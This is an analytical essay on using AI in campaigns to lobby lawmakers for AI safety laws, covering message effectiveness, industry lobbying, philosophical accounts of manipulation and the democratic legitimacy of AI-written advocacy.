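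### How many messages change a vote?

Michael Dickens's post *Writing Your Representatives* examines whether messaging lawmakers is worth the effort for causes such as AI safety. The post's model estimates that changing the outcome of one vote takes a median of 17,000 messages in the Michigan legislature and 2.2 million in Congress.

Dickens started from the results of Bergan's two experiments, in New Hampshire and Michigan, but assumed smaller effects as a precaution. Dickens then used congressional voting records to estimate how often a shift of a given size would have changed a result. Combining the two gives the chance that one message changes an outcome.

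As a rough illustration, 22 calls to each of Michigan's 148 legislators would be 3,256 calls. If they raised support by 12 percentage points, and each point added a 1.6% chance of changing the result, the campaign would have about a 19% chance of changing it, or one changed result for every 17,000 calls. If the true effect is only three points, which the small experiments can't rule out, it would take 68,000 calls per changed result. Dickens's own 90% range is 6,200 to 130,000.

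For Congress, Dickens scaled up by population, then doubled the result because members of Congress hear more from everyone. Starting from Michigan's 10 million people would give only about 1.2 million messages, so Dickens's figure of 2.2 million presumably assumes a smaller typical state. Nobody has tested whether influence scales with population.

More seriously, the model gives every message the same value. In Michigan, 65 calls to a legislator worked no better than 22. If the effect stops growing at 22 calls, a campaign reaches its 19% chance after 3,256 calls and the next 13,744 add nothing. A group would then do better to spread 17,000 calls across five bills. Dickens accepts that nobody can force a bill through with millions of messages and suggests using the model only for campaigns of ordinary size. Under the model, 19,000 messages would have a 1% chance of changing a vote in Congress.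 But that is about 36 messages per member, a small fraction of an office's weekly mail, so the true chance could be close to zero.

ControlAI's emails can be roughly compared with those in New Hampshire, where three emails per legislator raised support by 20 points, or one extra vote for every 15 emails. ControlAI needed 1,000 to 2,000 emails for each MP's signature. Part of the gap comes from the size of the electorate. An MP represents about 35 times as many people as a New Hampshire legislator, so 15 emails there are proportional to about 525 in Britain. Even after adjusting for this, ControlAI needed two to four times as many emails, and a signature commits an MP to much less than a vote.

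Dickens also estimated the cost of the messages, with a median of $440,000 for an outcome in Michigan and $58 million for one in Congress. Both figures work out to about $26 per message, which is mostly the value of a well-paid volunteer's time writing a personal letter. If a chatbot cut that time by 90% and the letters remained as effective, the Michigan figure would fall to $44,000. The letters would probably be less effective, though, because a letter's value as evidence of concern depends partly on the effort it took.

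### State laws and the midterms

Dickens would pay $58 million for a federal version of California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, which were signed in 2025 and require the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Because Congress has been slow to act, much of the American fight over AI rules has been about whether states may keep writing their own. A federal law that overrides state laws is said to pre-empt them.

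In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. PauseAI US, a group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful systems, asked its newsletter readers to take action against it. That July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a larger bill. But state attorneys general, governors and child-safety groups had also objected, and the margin was so wide that the result would have been the same without any one of these opponents. The dispute continued in December, when Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

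In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further than SB 53 by proposing a ban on superintelligence and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). ControlAI says it is working with legislators outside Britain on similar bans. Out-Law thought such a bill was unlikely to get far in a Republican Congress.

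Congress is about to change because Democrats won both chambers in November. According to García Martínez, Silicon Valley companies and investors had prepared to spend up to $200 million to unseat politicians they considered unfriendly to AI development, using two super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well, but that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

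How often a group's candidates win is weak evidence of its influence. Groups prefer to back likely winners, and in a year when Democrats win almost everywhere, a group that mostly backs Democrats will look successful whether or not its money changed any votes. The election matters to safety advocates mainly because it changes who chairs congressional committees, although any new law would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

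### What the industry can bring to bear

In Britain, AI companies concentrate on the ministers who write policy. Using official disclosures for the five quarters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the industry or its allies, and about one with ControlAI. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI, meetings with industry outnumbered others by almost nine to one. Google and its AI lab DeepMind had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for everyone outside the industry combined.

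The contrast exaggerates the imbalance somewhat. MPs don't have to disclose their meetings, so the records leave out ControlAI's main activity and any industry lobbying of MPs. Many of the 530 meetings were probably about investment or public services. Still, in the meetings on record, ministers at the department that leads on AI heard far more from the industry than from anyone else.

The American figures have a similar problem. García Martínez quotes a count of 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024, but Amazon's 126 also dealt with matters such as tax and labour law. Baumgartner and colleagues found a weak link between resources and results, so having many lobbyists doesn't guarantee success, but it does mean the industry can have one present whenever an amendment is discussed.

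Not all AI companies oppose the campaigns. Burnham said that leading labs, including Anthropic, had themselves become worried about the pace of development. But an executive who calls for rules in public may still send lobbyists to weaken a particular bill, so a company's support for regulation in general is a poor guide to what it will do about Sobel's bill.

### Where AI could help a safety campaign

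There is little public evidence that AI safety campaigns use AI to influence lawmakers. ControlAI credits its results to meetings, and its email tool offers a form letter or a blank space for the sender's own words. PauseAI's email builder lets people customise a form letter. Neither group appears to have reported using a language model to write, tailor or send its messages, though they may well use one privately, as most offices now do. Lawmakers are aware of the possibility. In the January debate, Lord Stevenson of Balmacara assured the House that no other agency, "alive or automatic", had helped with the speech.

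Any judgement about what AI could add to a campaign is therefore a forecast. It depends more on what is holding the campaign back than on what AI can write.

AI could probably help most with research. A campaign team of three has to follow every relevant bill, understand technical papers and answer hard questions on the spot, and an MP's office with two to five staff needs the same help. AI could flag an obscure clause in a cybersecurity bill early enough for an ally to amend it, or write a first draft of the amendment. The main limit would then be the time available to check its work. ControlAI used parliamentary lawyers for its draft bill, and a campaign that used a chatbot instead might give its allies a bill that officials could easily find fault with.

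AI companies can use the same tools, but they already employ policy teams, so AI research help should add less to their lobbying than to a safety campaign's. They would more likely respond with information that chatbots can't look up, such as unpublished details of how their own systems work. A safety campaign can match that only through whistleblowers or outside testing. False claims could damage the campaign's credibility, because an MP who repeats one in a debate will remember who supplied it.

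AI could also tailor briefings to each lawmaker. García Martínez found that a lawmaker's party mattered less than whether they had studied computing, worked on environmental problems or had a child in the technology industry. A model could find much of this in speeches and biographies before a meeting. But the experiments found that personalisation added very little, and ControlAI's staff seem to have had time to prepare. They held 160 meetings over 16 months, so even if two of the three staff attended every one, each person averaged fewer than two a week. Getting invited and building trust were probably harder than preparing. García Martínez describes learning from a colleague to accept an MP's offer of coffee even when the meeting was running late, because rushing through the talking points makes a visitor look like a salesperson.

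Opponents could tailor their briefings just as easily, and they have better access to ministers. Tailoring also makes it tempting to tell Conservatives one story and Labour MPs another. García Martínez advises against this: "Don't make arguments others can't repeat". Supporters from different parties compare what they have been told, and ControlAI depends on them to recommend it to one another.

AI translation is a smaller gain but a fairly safe one. ControlAI works in Canada, Germany, Britain and the United States, and its *2025 Impact report* sets out plans to be present in every G7 country, which would add France, Italy and Japan. One person in Canada met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, so a small team can reach many lawmakers if it has good material in the right languages. It would still need people who know how each parliament works and what its members worry about. Multinational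 companies already have local staff, so cheap translation should slightly reduce their advantage. A bad translation would be embarrassing but forgivable, unless it led the campaign to promise different things in different countries.

Recruiting callers looks promising in the petition experiments but much less so on ControlAI's mailing list, which has an average of 77 subscribers per constituency. Suppose an AI agent texts all 77, 5% reply, and a conversation raises the chance of a call by 10 percentage points, the same hopeful assumptions as in the earlier American example. The MP would get about 0.4 extra calls. Concentrating on a few important MPs wouldn't help, because each would still have only about 77 subscribers who could call. The campaign needs to find more supporters before it works on better ways to prompt them.

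A company with millions of customers has no such shortage, and could use the same software to ask them to oppose a bill. A safety campaign would also have to disclose that its recruiter was a chatbot. If a group warning about manipulative AI had used a chatbot posing as a volunteer, people who found out would have good reason to feel cheated, and some would tell their MP.

AI could make its most visible difference by increasing the volume of mail, but that would probably be its least useful contribution. ControlAI's 10,000 emails won perhaps ten signatures. A language model could help supporters send 100,000, each worded differently, but offices already discount bulk mail and would discount it further once they noticed. Opponents with $200 million to spend could send more. The extra mail might then give neither side an advantage and leave lawmakers trusting their mail less, which would hurt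 the side with fewer other ways to reach them.

Inventing senders would be far worse. A gas company whose supporters disown their emails loses an argument about a pipeline but keeps its customers and money. ControlAI's main asset is the more than 125 lawmakers willing to have their names and faces on its website. If a newspaper found forged constituents behind the campaign, each of those lawmakers would have to explain the association, and the easiest response would be to withdraw. Other safety groups would suffer too, since few MPs could tell them apart. A later section considers whether the danger of extinction could ever excuse such deception. As a tactic, it would risk the results of two years of briefings to send the kind of message that has so far influenced the fewest lawmakers.

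## When persuading a lawmaker becomes manipulation

Forging a constituent's letter is plainly deceptive, but much of what AI can do for an advocate is harder to judge. A campaign might show an aide only the facts that help its case, or time a message to reach a senator on a painful anniversary. Philosophers disagree about what makes a tactic manipulative, and the answer affects what a campaign may fairly do and what it should disclose.

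Manipulation is usually contrasted with rational persuasion, deception and coercion. Suppose an advocate wants a House member to vote for an AI testing bill. Rational persuasion means giving the member reasons to weigh, such as evidence that testing catches dangerous faults. Deception means causing a false belief, for example by inventing a test result. Coercion means leaving the member no acceptable alternative, for example by threatening to publish stolen medical records. Manipulation steers a choice without relying on honest reasons or coercion. It often involves deception, but a manipulator can also use true statements, flattery or guilt.

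Open offers are a borderline case. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, count an incentive that the target can refuse as persuasion, so on their view a group that openly offers its endorsement for a yes vote isn't manipulating the member, though the offer may be wrong for other reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes a rival view on which pressure that falls short of coercion is manipulative. That view fits nagging and emotional blackmail, but it fits politics poorly, because elections exist partly to let voters pressure lawmakers with warnings like "I'll vote against you."

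### What makes influence manipulative

Susser and colleagues think the defining feature of manipulation is that it is hidden. A manipulator influences someone's decision without their conscious awareness, or keeps them from becoming aware by undermining assumptions they can normally rely on. People can be influenced openly without knowing everything that affects them. A smoker who sees a gruesome photograph on a cigarette packet can guess who put it there and why. But suppose the alcohol lobby had paid officials to add the photographs, hoping that smokers would drink instead. The smoker's reasonable guess would be wrong, so the influence would be hidden.

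One objection is that some manipulation happens openly. In an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She sees what he is doing but cancels the trip out of guilt. Susser and colleagues reply that such cases aren't manipulation. If the daughter can't resist, her father has coerced her, and if she can but doesn't, she has acted on a bad reason. The reply is consistent, but neither "coercion" nor "persuasion" seems the right word for what the father did.

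Other philosophers say that manipulation bypasses reason, as subliminal advertisements would if they worked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this definition is either too narrow or too broad. Taken literally, it covers almost nothing a lobbyist does, because even a flattered or frightened lawmaker still thinks before voting. But if bypassing reason means any influence that isn't a reason, then even dressing smartly for the meeting counts. Massimo Renzo avoids both problems because he thinks a manipulator works through the target's reasoning and interferes with it, so that the target responds less well to the reasons they have. It is still unclear which reasons count, since a lawmaker has reasons to serve the district, the country, the party and their own career, and a message that draws attention to one may distract from another.

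Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) describes manipulation as moving a person's beliefs, desires or emotions away from certain ideals, such as that beliefs should be true and emotions should fit the situation. On this account, influence is manipulative only if the person exerting it thinks the resulting belief, desire or emotion is faulty. An advocate who sincerely but wrongly believes that a bill will close hospitals therefore isn't manipulating a lawmaker by saying so.

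Open pressure is a problem for this account too. An aide who gives in after ten calls a day may have no false beliefs or misplaced emotions, only a wish for the calls to stop. In a 2025 book, Noggle replied by widening the account to cover mistakes in general, including the mistake of acting against one's better judgement. The encyclopedia entry, which Noggle also wrote, leaves open whether the wider account will convince people.

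A second difficulty matters more for AI. Noggle (2021) acknowledges in *Manipulation in Politics* that dozens of people may work on one political advertisement, so it is unclear whose opinion of the reasons it gives should count. If a chatbot writes a misleading paragraph and staff members approve it, perhaps nobody involved thought it was misleading.

Klenk's answer in *(Online) manipulation* (2021) depends on why someone chose a method of influence. On this account, a person acts manipulatively if they try to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether their method shows that person any reasons for it. One way to check is to ask whether the advocate would have sent the same message even if it gave the reader no reason to agree. The three staff members might fail that test without meaning to mislead anyone. Klenk originally called this "carelessness" but prefers "indifference"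 in *Rethinking Manipulation*, because many manipulators plan with great care.

Critics can object that this makes much of ordinary life manipulative, including most selling. Klenk accepts that but replies that manipulation isn't always wrong, since parents often manage small children this way. Much of professional advocacy would then count as manipulative, because campaigns routinely choose whichever wording performs best in tests. But we would still need some other way to tell which of that advocacy is wrong.

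Even so, the indifference account is the most useful for AI. A model trained to pick the most persuasive reply, like the one Hackenburg and colleagues built, may well pick good arguments, but it would pick a false claim just as readily if that claim scored higher. An advocate using such a model could therefore manipulate people without meaning to. *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* associates this risk with generative AI in particular.

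Some philosophers would trace manipulation by software back to a designer who took too little care to prevent it. Others would say that software can't manipulate anyone because it has no intentions. The first view seems better for advocacy, because under the second a campaign could avoid the charge of manipulation by letting a chatbot choose its tactics.

### Five uses of AI

The accounts disagree less about lobbying than you might expect from their definitions. The table applies each account to five cases, using Renzo's version of the view about reason. None of these philosophers discusses these exact cases, so the verdicts are inferences from their definitions.

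| Case | Hidden influence | Interference with reasoning | Faulty mental states | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constituent edits and signs an AI-written letter | No | No | No | No |
| A campaign uses people's names without consent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A briefing contains only true facts that favour one side | If its source or purpose is hidden | If the selection is meant to prevent a sound decision | If the advocate thinks the overall picture is misleading | If the advocate cares only about what works |
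| Messages exploit a lawmaker's fears or grief | Yes, unless the lawmaker can see what is happening | Yes | If the advocate thinks the emotion is out of place | Yes, if chosen only for its effect |
| A chatbot recruits callers without revealing its aim | Yes | If it leads people to misjudge their reasons for calling | If it makes people think it is neutral | If its operator cares only about the number of calls |

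**The edited letter.** Suppose the woman in Ohio asks a chatbot for a letter supporting the testing bill. She adds the part about her brother's clinic, deletes a claim she doubts and signs the letter. She is giving her representative her own reasons in borrowed words, as people do when they sign a form letter. The office might wrongly assume that she spent an hour writing, but she hasn't tried to create that impression. She would be lying, though, if she told the chatbot to add that she had stayed up all night over the letter.

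Sending letters under the names of constituents who didn't send them is, most simply, deception. It makes a lawmaker's office believe that a particular constituent cared enough to write. That belief is false even if the letter's arguments are excellent and the person named agrees with them.

The accounts differ most over one-sided briefings. A briefing might truthfully report that three states have passed similar testing laws and that no AI company has left any of them, but omit a fourth state, where two companies left.

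If a page has the advocate's name at the top, the aide knows to expect one side of the story, and little is hidden. If the same page comes from an institute that conceals its funding, the aide will trust it more than they should. Susser and colleagues make a similar point about Minnesota's attempt to get more residents to pay their taxes by telling them that 90% already did. The figure was true, but they call the tactic "plausibly manipulative" because its purpose may have been hidden.

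For Noggle, what matters is why the advocate left out the fourth state. An advocate who considers it a freak case may honestly think the briefing is fair, but one who considers it the best comparison is trying to create an impression they believe to be wrong, even if they put their name on the briefing.

Keith Dowding, whose work Noggle summarises, sets a much higher standard for honest political argument. He says advocates should offer only the reasons that convinced them and be willing to change their minds. Few lobbyists would meet this standard, since one whose client is worried about profits, for instance, couldn't talk only about jobs. Nathaniel Klemp allows a middle category, "strategic persuasion", which is less admirable than open deliberation but still legitimate in politics. Choosing favourable facts belongs in this category, but leaving out a fact that would reverse the impression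 given by the others is much closer to deception.

Suppose a campaign uses an AI model to infer, from a senator's speeches and an old obituary, that the senator still grieves for a brother who died after a hospital error. The campaign exploits that grief by sending the senator a story about a dying brother on the anniversary of the death. The senator has no way of knowing why the story arrived that day. Susser and colleagues consider manipulation more worrying the more closely it targets one person's weaknesses.

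On Noggle's account, the campaign could argue that grief over a hospital error is a fitting response if the bill concerns hospital software. A bereaved sister who testifies at a hearing also stirs up grief, and hardly anyone would accuse her of manipulation, but she is telling her own story and everyone in the room can see why she is there. Dowding's conditions for emotional appeals explain the difference. The speaker should really feel the emotion, and for the same reason that the listener is asked to feel it.

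Learning about a lawmaker isn't wrong in itself. An advocate who finds out that a member studied computing can give a more technical briefing, which makes the reasons easier for the member to judge. Exploiting a member's grief may not work, since personalisation added very little in the experiments on the public, but it would be wrong even if it failed. Susser and colleagues reserve the word "manipulation" for attempts that succeed, but they call a practice manipulative because of its strategy, whether or not it succeeds.

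**The undisclosed recruiter.** A chatbot presents itself to citizens as a guide to AI policy, but its instructions are to get them to call Congress. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues gave their model similar instructions in the petition experiments. Everything the chatbot tells people about the bill may be true, and some may be glad it helped them find the number. But people judge advice partly by what the adviser wants. Someone who thinks they are talking to a neutral guide will probably check its arguments less carefully than a campaigner's.

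### Whether lawmakers are fair game

Manipulation isn't always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Shlomo Cohen goes further, arguing that manipulation is not inherently bad, partly because it eases friction in social and political life. A more common view is that manipulation is wrong unless the setting makes it acceptable or other considerations outweigh it.

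The better defence of lobbying is its setting, because lawmakers have chosen a job in which people compete to influence them. Similarly, a footballer doesn't wrong a goalkeeper by pretending to shoot left, because both agreed to play a game in which players do this. Lawmakers also know that lobbyists take sides, can ask an opponent for the opposing case, and have staff to check claims.

Patricia Greenspan's view that manipulation is wrong when it breaks the terms of a relationship also supports some leniency toward lobbyists, because aides expect them to be partisan. But aides also expect a lobbyist's facts to be true and the client to be real, and a senator who expects advocacy hasn't agreed to let strangers search an obituary for weak points.

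Lawmakers are also better protected from misleading briefings on some bills than on others. On a prominent bill, opponents will probably point out whatever a briefing omits. On an obscure one, the advocate may be the only outsider who contacts the office, in which case nobody else will point out the omission. Advocates therefore have the strongest duty to volunteer awkward facts on obscure bills, where those facts are easiest to leave out.

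The comparison with football fails because a goalkeeper who dives the wrong way concedes a goal for a team that agreed to play, while a lobbyist who fools a lawmaker largely harms people who never agreed to anything. Susser and colleagues think people should tolerate less interference in politics than in shopping, and a lawmaker's power over others is a good reason to apply that standard to lawmakers as well as voters.

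Manipulation can also seem excusable when the people using it have no power. Greenspan notes that people have often recommended it to women in societies where they couldn't pursue their aims openly. A small charity that can't get a meeting with a minister might make a similar argument. The argument is strongest when no honest method is available, which is rarely the case for advocacy groups in a democracy. ControlAI, for example, got its meetings despite starting with no contacts in Parliament.

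### Who is wronged

Forged letters wrong at least three groups of people. The campaign deceives the lawmaker. It also speaks for the people whose names it uses without getting their permission. This doesn't manipulate them, because the campaign never tries to influence their decisions, but they could complain even if the office threw the letter away unread. Other constituents are harmed because fake letters compete with their real ones and make staff more suspicious of all mail.

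Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some separate right. This may not be true in every case, but it is useful for judging advocacy, because the separate right is often easier to identify than the manipulation. People have a right to decide what goes out under their name. Permission for one purpose doesn't cover every other purpose, which is the problem with the general opt-in that Williams's representative described in the North Carolina pipeline campaign.

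In the case of the undisclosed recruiter, the main victim is the citizen. The callers are real, and if they sincerely support the bill, the lawmaker learns something true. The campaign misleads the lawmaker only if it presents the calls as spontaneous. But it wrongs the callers in a way Renzo's account describes well, by using their ability to weigh reasons as a tool for its own purposes, even if the bill is good for them. Most philosophers accept that manipulating someone for that person's benefit can still wrong them, so showing that a hidden nudge helps people doesn't settle whether it is acceptable.

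The grieving senator has personal grounds to object to the message, whether or not it changes the vote. If it does, constituents can object too, because their representative voted for reasons that had little to do with them.

### What disclosure can fix

A "written with AI" label would help little in most of these cases, because the important facts are usually who is behind a message and what they want.

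The woman in Ohio has done nothing that needs fixing. An AI label might help the office judge how much effort she made, but it might also lead staff to discount a real constituent's opinion. If staff ask her directly, she should tell the truth.

No label can make up for using people's names without their consent. The campaign would have to ask them first. If they had read and approved the letters, it wouldn't matter much whether a person or a chatbot wrote the text.

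The useful thing to disclose about the one-sided briefing is who paid for it, because the aide can then judge how sceptical to be and whose opponents to call. But the aide still won't learn about the fourth state that the briefing left out, so an advocate who names the client can still mislead.

Philosophers disagree most sharply about the case of exploited grief. Suppose the campaign added a note saying, "We chose today because it is the anniversary of your brother's death." If manipulation has to be hidden, the appeal is no longer manipulative, because the senator can now take the campaign's motive into account. Klenk thinks that requiring manipulation to be hidden puts the responsibility in the wrong place. Conduct would stop being manipulative whenever the target happened to see through it, and targets might even seem at fault for failing to notice.

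Klenk's argument is stronger. The note would make the message more honest, but most people would still find the message cruel. The note is mainly useful as a test a campaign can apply before sending anything. If the staff would be ashamed to explain to the senator why they chose the message, they probably shouldn't send it.

Experiments can't settle whether disclosing the use of AI keeps persuasion from being manipulative. Chen and colleagues' chatbot was no less persuasive when it presented itself as an AI. People may have failed to protect themselves against an influence they knew about, or the chatbot may have given them good reasons, which should be just as convincing whoever supplies them.

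Disclosure helps most with the recruiting chatbot, provided that it tells people who the chatbot works for and what it will ask them to do. That matters more to them than knowing it is an AI model. The chatbot could open with, "I work for a campaign that supports the AI testing bill, and I'm going to ask you to call your representative." People could then leave, argue or ask for the other side's case. The campaign would still have to make sure the chatbot told the truth and stopped asking once someone said no.

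## Whether AI-assisted advocacy is democratically legitimate

A campaign can make lawmaking less fair without manipulating anyone. Suppose a company opposes the AI testing bill and asks its millions of customers to write to Congress. It says openly who it is and checks every claim, so it deceives nobody, but a charity that supports the bill has no customers to ask. Benn and Lazar (2021) argue in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* that the usual objections to AI-driven targeting are stronger as objections to how a society distributes power than as objections to how one person treats another.

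A decision procedure is democratically legitimate when it gives citizens reason to accept its results even when they disagree with them. If the testing bill fails by two votes, the woman in Ohio who wrote in support of it may still have good reason to accept the result, unless the process treated her unfairly.

### Three views of legitimacy

In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, Thomas Christiano (2011) starts from the fact that people disagree about justice. They can't all have the laws they think just, but they can settle their disagreements in a way that lets everyone see that society treats them as equals. Christiano thinks democracy does this by giving everyone an equal say. Someone who loses a fair vote and refuses to accept the result is claiming more than an equal say.

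In *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy*, Christiano says people should have equal shares of effective political power, which requires more than equal votes, and that inequality is defensible only if it leaves the less powerful with more power than they would otherwise have. Effective power includes understanding how politics affects your interests and being able to get your message to others. Christiano compares a voter without that understanding to someone who owns a car but doesn't know how to use it or where to go.

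Jürgen Habermas is more concerned with how people reach a decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* quotes his underlying principle that a rule is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discussion. In such a discussion, anyone may take part, question any claim and raise any need. Nobody uses coercion, and speakers assert only what they believe. No legislature meets this standard, and no real discussion could include everyone a law affects, so participants have to imagine the objections of those who are absent.

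Habermas (2006), in *Political Communication in Media Society*, argues that in a large country the process should be public, give everyone an equal opportunity to take part and be likely to produce reasonable outcomes. He doesn't object to some groups being powerful, but says that a group that turns its economic power into pressure on government must do so through the "public sphere" (the news media and everyday discussion in which public opinion forms).

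In *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson argue that citizens and lawmakers should justify the laws they impose on one another with reasons that others can understand and that nobody looking for fair terms of cooperation could reasonably reject. Decisions are binding, but people can challenge them later. Gutmann and Thompson allow interest groups to bargain, as long as someone can publicly justify making decisions that way. A private meeting between a lobbyist and an aide can therefore be legitimate if the lawmaker can give the public a good reason for the vote that follows.

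On a third, more practical view, legitimacy depends on accurate and accountable representation. Lawmakers need to know what citizens want, and citizens need to know what lawmakers have done so they can decide whether to vote them out. Kreps and Kriner (2023), in *How AI Threatens Democracy*, fear that AI could interfere with both, and with the trust they depend on.

Whether a campaign looks good can depend on one's view of democracy. Suppose a billionaire pays for an accurate survey of every House district and sends the results privately to each member. This improves representation because members know more about their voters. Christiano could object that one rich person chose the questions, and Habermas could object that nobody else can examine the results.

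### The equality argument

The most common objection to AI-assisted advocacy is that it favours whoever can pay for the most of it:

1. A lawmaking process is legitimate only if citizens have a roughly equal opportunity to influence it.
2. Lawmakers and their staff have limited attention, so advocates compete for it.
3. AI lets groups with more money send more messages and aim them better.
4. AI therefore gives those groups a larger share of influence, which makes the process less legitimate.

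The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier argued for the third premise in January 2023, in Schneier on Security's *How ChatGPT Hijacks Democracy*. They worried more about the targeting than the letters. They imagined a system that finds members of Congress who have influence over party leaders but attract few lobbyists, works out which outside group matters most to each member, and calculates how large a donation that group would need. Lobbying firms tend to stay within one state because procedures vary from state to state, but AI could help one firm work in all fifty.

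Christiano adds that the messages are likely to lean toward the views of richer people, who pay for most large communication campaigns because such campaigns are expensive. Those views differ on average from everyone else's, for example on redistribution. Even a message that changes the choice of only one recipient in 1,000 changes 10,000 choices if it reaches 10 million people.

The best objection to this argument is Habermas's view that unequal means among groups don't necessarily distort public opinion. In a healthy public sphere, a powerful group can get its way only by giving reasons that survive criticism, so its money pays for relevant facts and arguments. If an industry spends $10 million proving that a bill has a serious flaw, everyone benefits from knowing about the flaw.

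But Habermas attaches two conditions: an independent press and citizens who can answer back. Debate on a prominent bill may come close to meeting them. A lobbyist's private briefing on an obscure clause meets neither, because no journalist or opponent sees it. The targeting that Sanders and Schneier describe is worrying for the same reason, since it directs advocates to where they will meet the least competition. The equality argument therefore applies more strongly to quiet, well-aimed lobbying than to the mass email campaigns that get most of the publicity.

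### The access argument

AI also helps people whom lawmakers seldom hear from. Citizens are entitled to tell their representatives what they think, but many lack the time, fluent English or knowledge of how a bill works. Rich people and companies have long paid others to write for them. AI gives nearly everyone the same help at little or no cost, so discouraging its use would protect an advantage the rich have.

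Sanders and Schneier hold this view too. In *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (Schneier on Security, 2026), they distinguish good uses from bad ones by the "power dynamic". A citizen who uses AI to describe an experience to a legislator makes power more equal, while a company that uses it to fake public support concentrates power. In *We Don’t Need to Reinvent our Democracy to Save it from AI* (Belfer Center, 2023), they argue that if a message matches what a real person means, it shouldn't matter whether an AI or a human assistant helped write it. Aggressive attempts to detect AI text would also catch constituents who use AI to translate their words.

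Government agencies find general comments easy to dismiss and prefer specific ones they can act on, which most people don't have time to write. *Is AI Good for Democracy?* (Schneier on Security, 2026) points out that AI makes writing them much easier, and cites an estimate that a fifth of public submissions to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau involved AI in 2025.

The most serious objection is that a better letter may not give its sender more power in Christiano's sense. Christiano imagines a society of employers and employees. Employers have to follow law and politics for their work, and pick up more from colleagues who do the same. Employees in simple, non-union jobs learn little about either at work, and so do their friends. If a chatbot writes these employees a polished letter about a labour bill they don't understand, they can send it but still can't tell whether the bill would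 help. Sanders and Schneier share part of this worry, because AI can add legal or historical claims that a citizen can't reasonably check.

But a chatbot can also explain the bill. An employee could ask what the bill would do to overtime pay, what its opponents say and which committee is considering it, much as an employer might ask a lawyer friend. That would provide some of the understanding that Christiano thinks employees lack. How much it helps depends on whether the chatbot's account is fair. AI regulation is an awkward case because the woman in Ohio would be using a product of one of the companies that the testing bill would regulate.

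The access argument also gets weaker as the citizen does less. In *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), Schneier and Sanders suggest that AI could learn people's views and take part in politics for them. They think this could make government more responsive, but only if it doesn't erode people's democratic instincts. A letter that nobody read before it was sent is a prediction of what the citizen would say, and even an accurate prediction doesn't give that citizen a voice.

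### Compared with the lobbying that already exists

Both arguments depend on how AI changes a system that was already unequal. Long before ChatGPT, few ordinary citizens testified at congressional hearings, and campaign donors found it easier to get meetings with lawmakers.

An example with invented numbers shows how AI could worsen, preserve or reduce the inequality. Suppose a company has $1 million to spend on briefings for lawmakers, a charity has $10,000, and each briefing costs $1,000 to research and write. AI then cuts that cost to $100.

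| Situation | Company's briefings | Charity's briefings | Charity's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| AI makes briefings cheaper for both | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| AI makes them cheaper, but only after $50,000 in set-up costs | 9,500 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Before AI, if offices ignore all but a group's first 100 | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| With cheap AI, if offices ignore all but a group's first 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% |

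If influence depends on a group's share of the briefings, cheap AI preserves the existing inequality. Set-up costs widen it, because a charity that can't afford the tool has to keep writing by hand. But if lawmakers' offices ignore briefings beyond a certain number, a company wastes most of its extra briefings and the charity catches up.

For research and drafting, the last row is probably closest to reality, because ordinary chatbots have almost no set-up costs and the first good briefing on a bill is far more useful than the hundredth. Targeting is closer to the third row, since it takes data and specialist staff.

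Helping every group write good briefings wouldn't give them equal influence. Lawmakers would still have to choose between advocates, and they may rely more on whom they know and who supports their campaigns. AI could therefore make unequal access more important. In 2023, Sanders and Schneier hoped that AI might give "lobbying power to the powerless", but thought it would probably strengthen the already powerful, because good lobbying still needs insiders and money. Jackson and Woolley (2025), in *AI’s Real Dangers For Democracy*, also warn that AI could add to existing trends towards concentrated wealth and power.

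Sanders and Schneier mostly propose remedies that have nothing to do with AI, including limits on campaign contributions, fuller disclosure of lobbying, paid leave for people to testify and childcare at public meetings. This makes sense if the main inequality is in access. Making it harder to send AI-written letters would not affect the company's lobbyists and donors, but it would take away one of the few things the charity has gained.

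### The noise argument

Even if everyone had the same tools and used them honestly, AI-assisted messages could make representation worse. Lawmakers need to know what citizens want and how strongly they feel. They learn less about this from letters once AI has made writing easy, as in the earlier example of the 50 letters. As a result, they represent all their constituents worse, including people who never used AI.

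Kreps and Kriner expect lawmakers to become sceptical of everything they receive. People who write sincerely have done nothing wrong, and each gains a little by writing, but the extra volume makes it harder for everyone to be heard.

Noise can also make influence less equal. If officials have no good way to tell which messages matter, they will choose on some other basis. In a 2023 essay reprinted by ArcaMax, Schneier and Sanders suggest that "who donated the most to our campaign" then becomes a reasonable way to set priorities.

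A critic could reply that constituent mail was never a good guide to public opinion. The people who write aren't typical of their district, and the staff who read their mail still misjudge what the district wants. Kreps and Kriner suggest that lawmakers could rely more on polls and town meetings. A good poll gives every adult in the district an equal chance of being asked, which fits Christiano's ideal better than counting letters. If AI makes the mail useless as a guide and lawmakers commission polls instead, citizens might be better represented.

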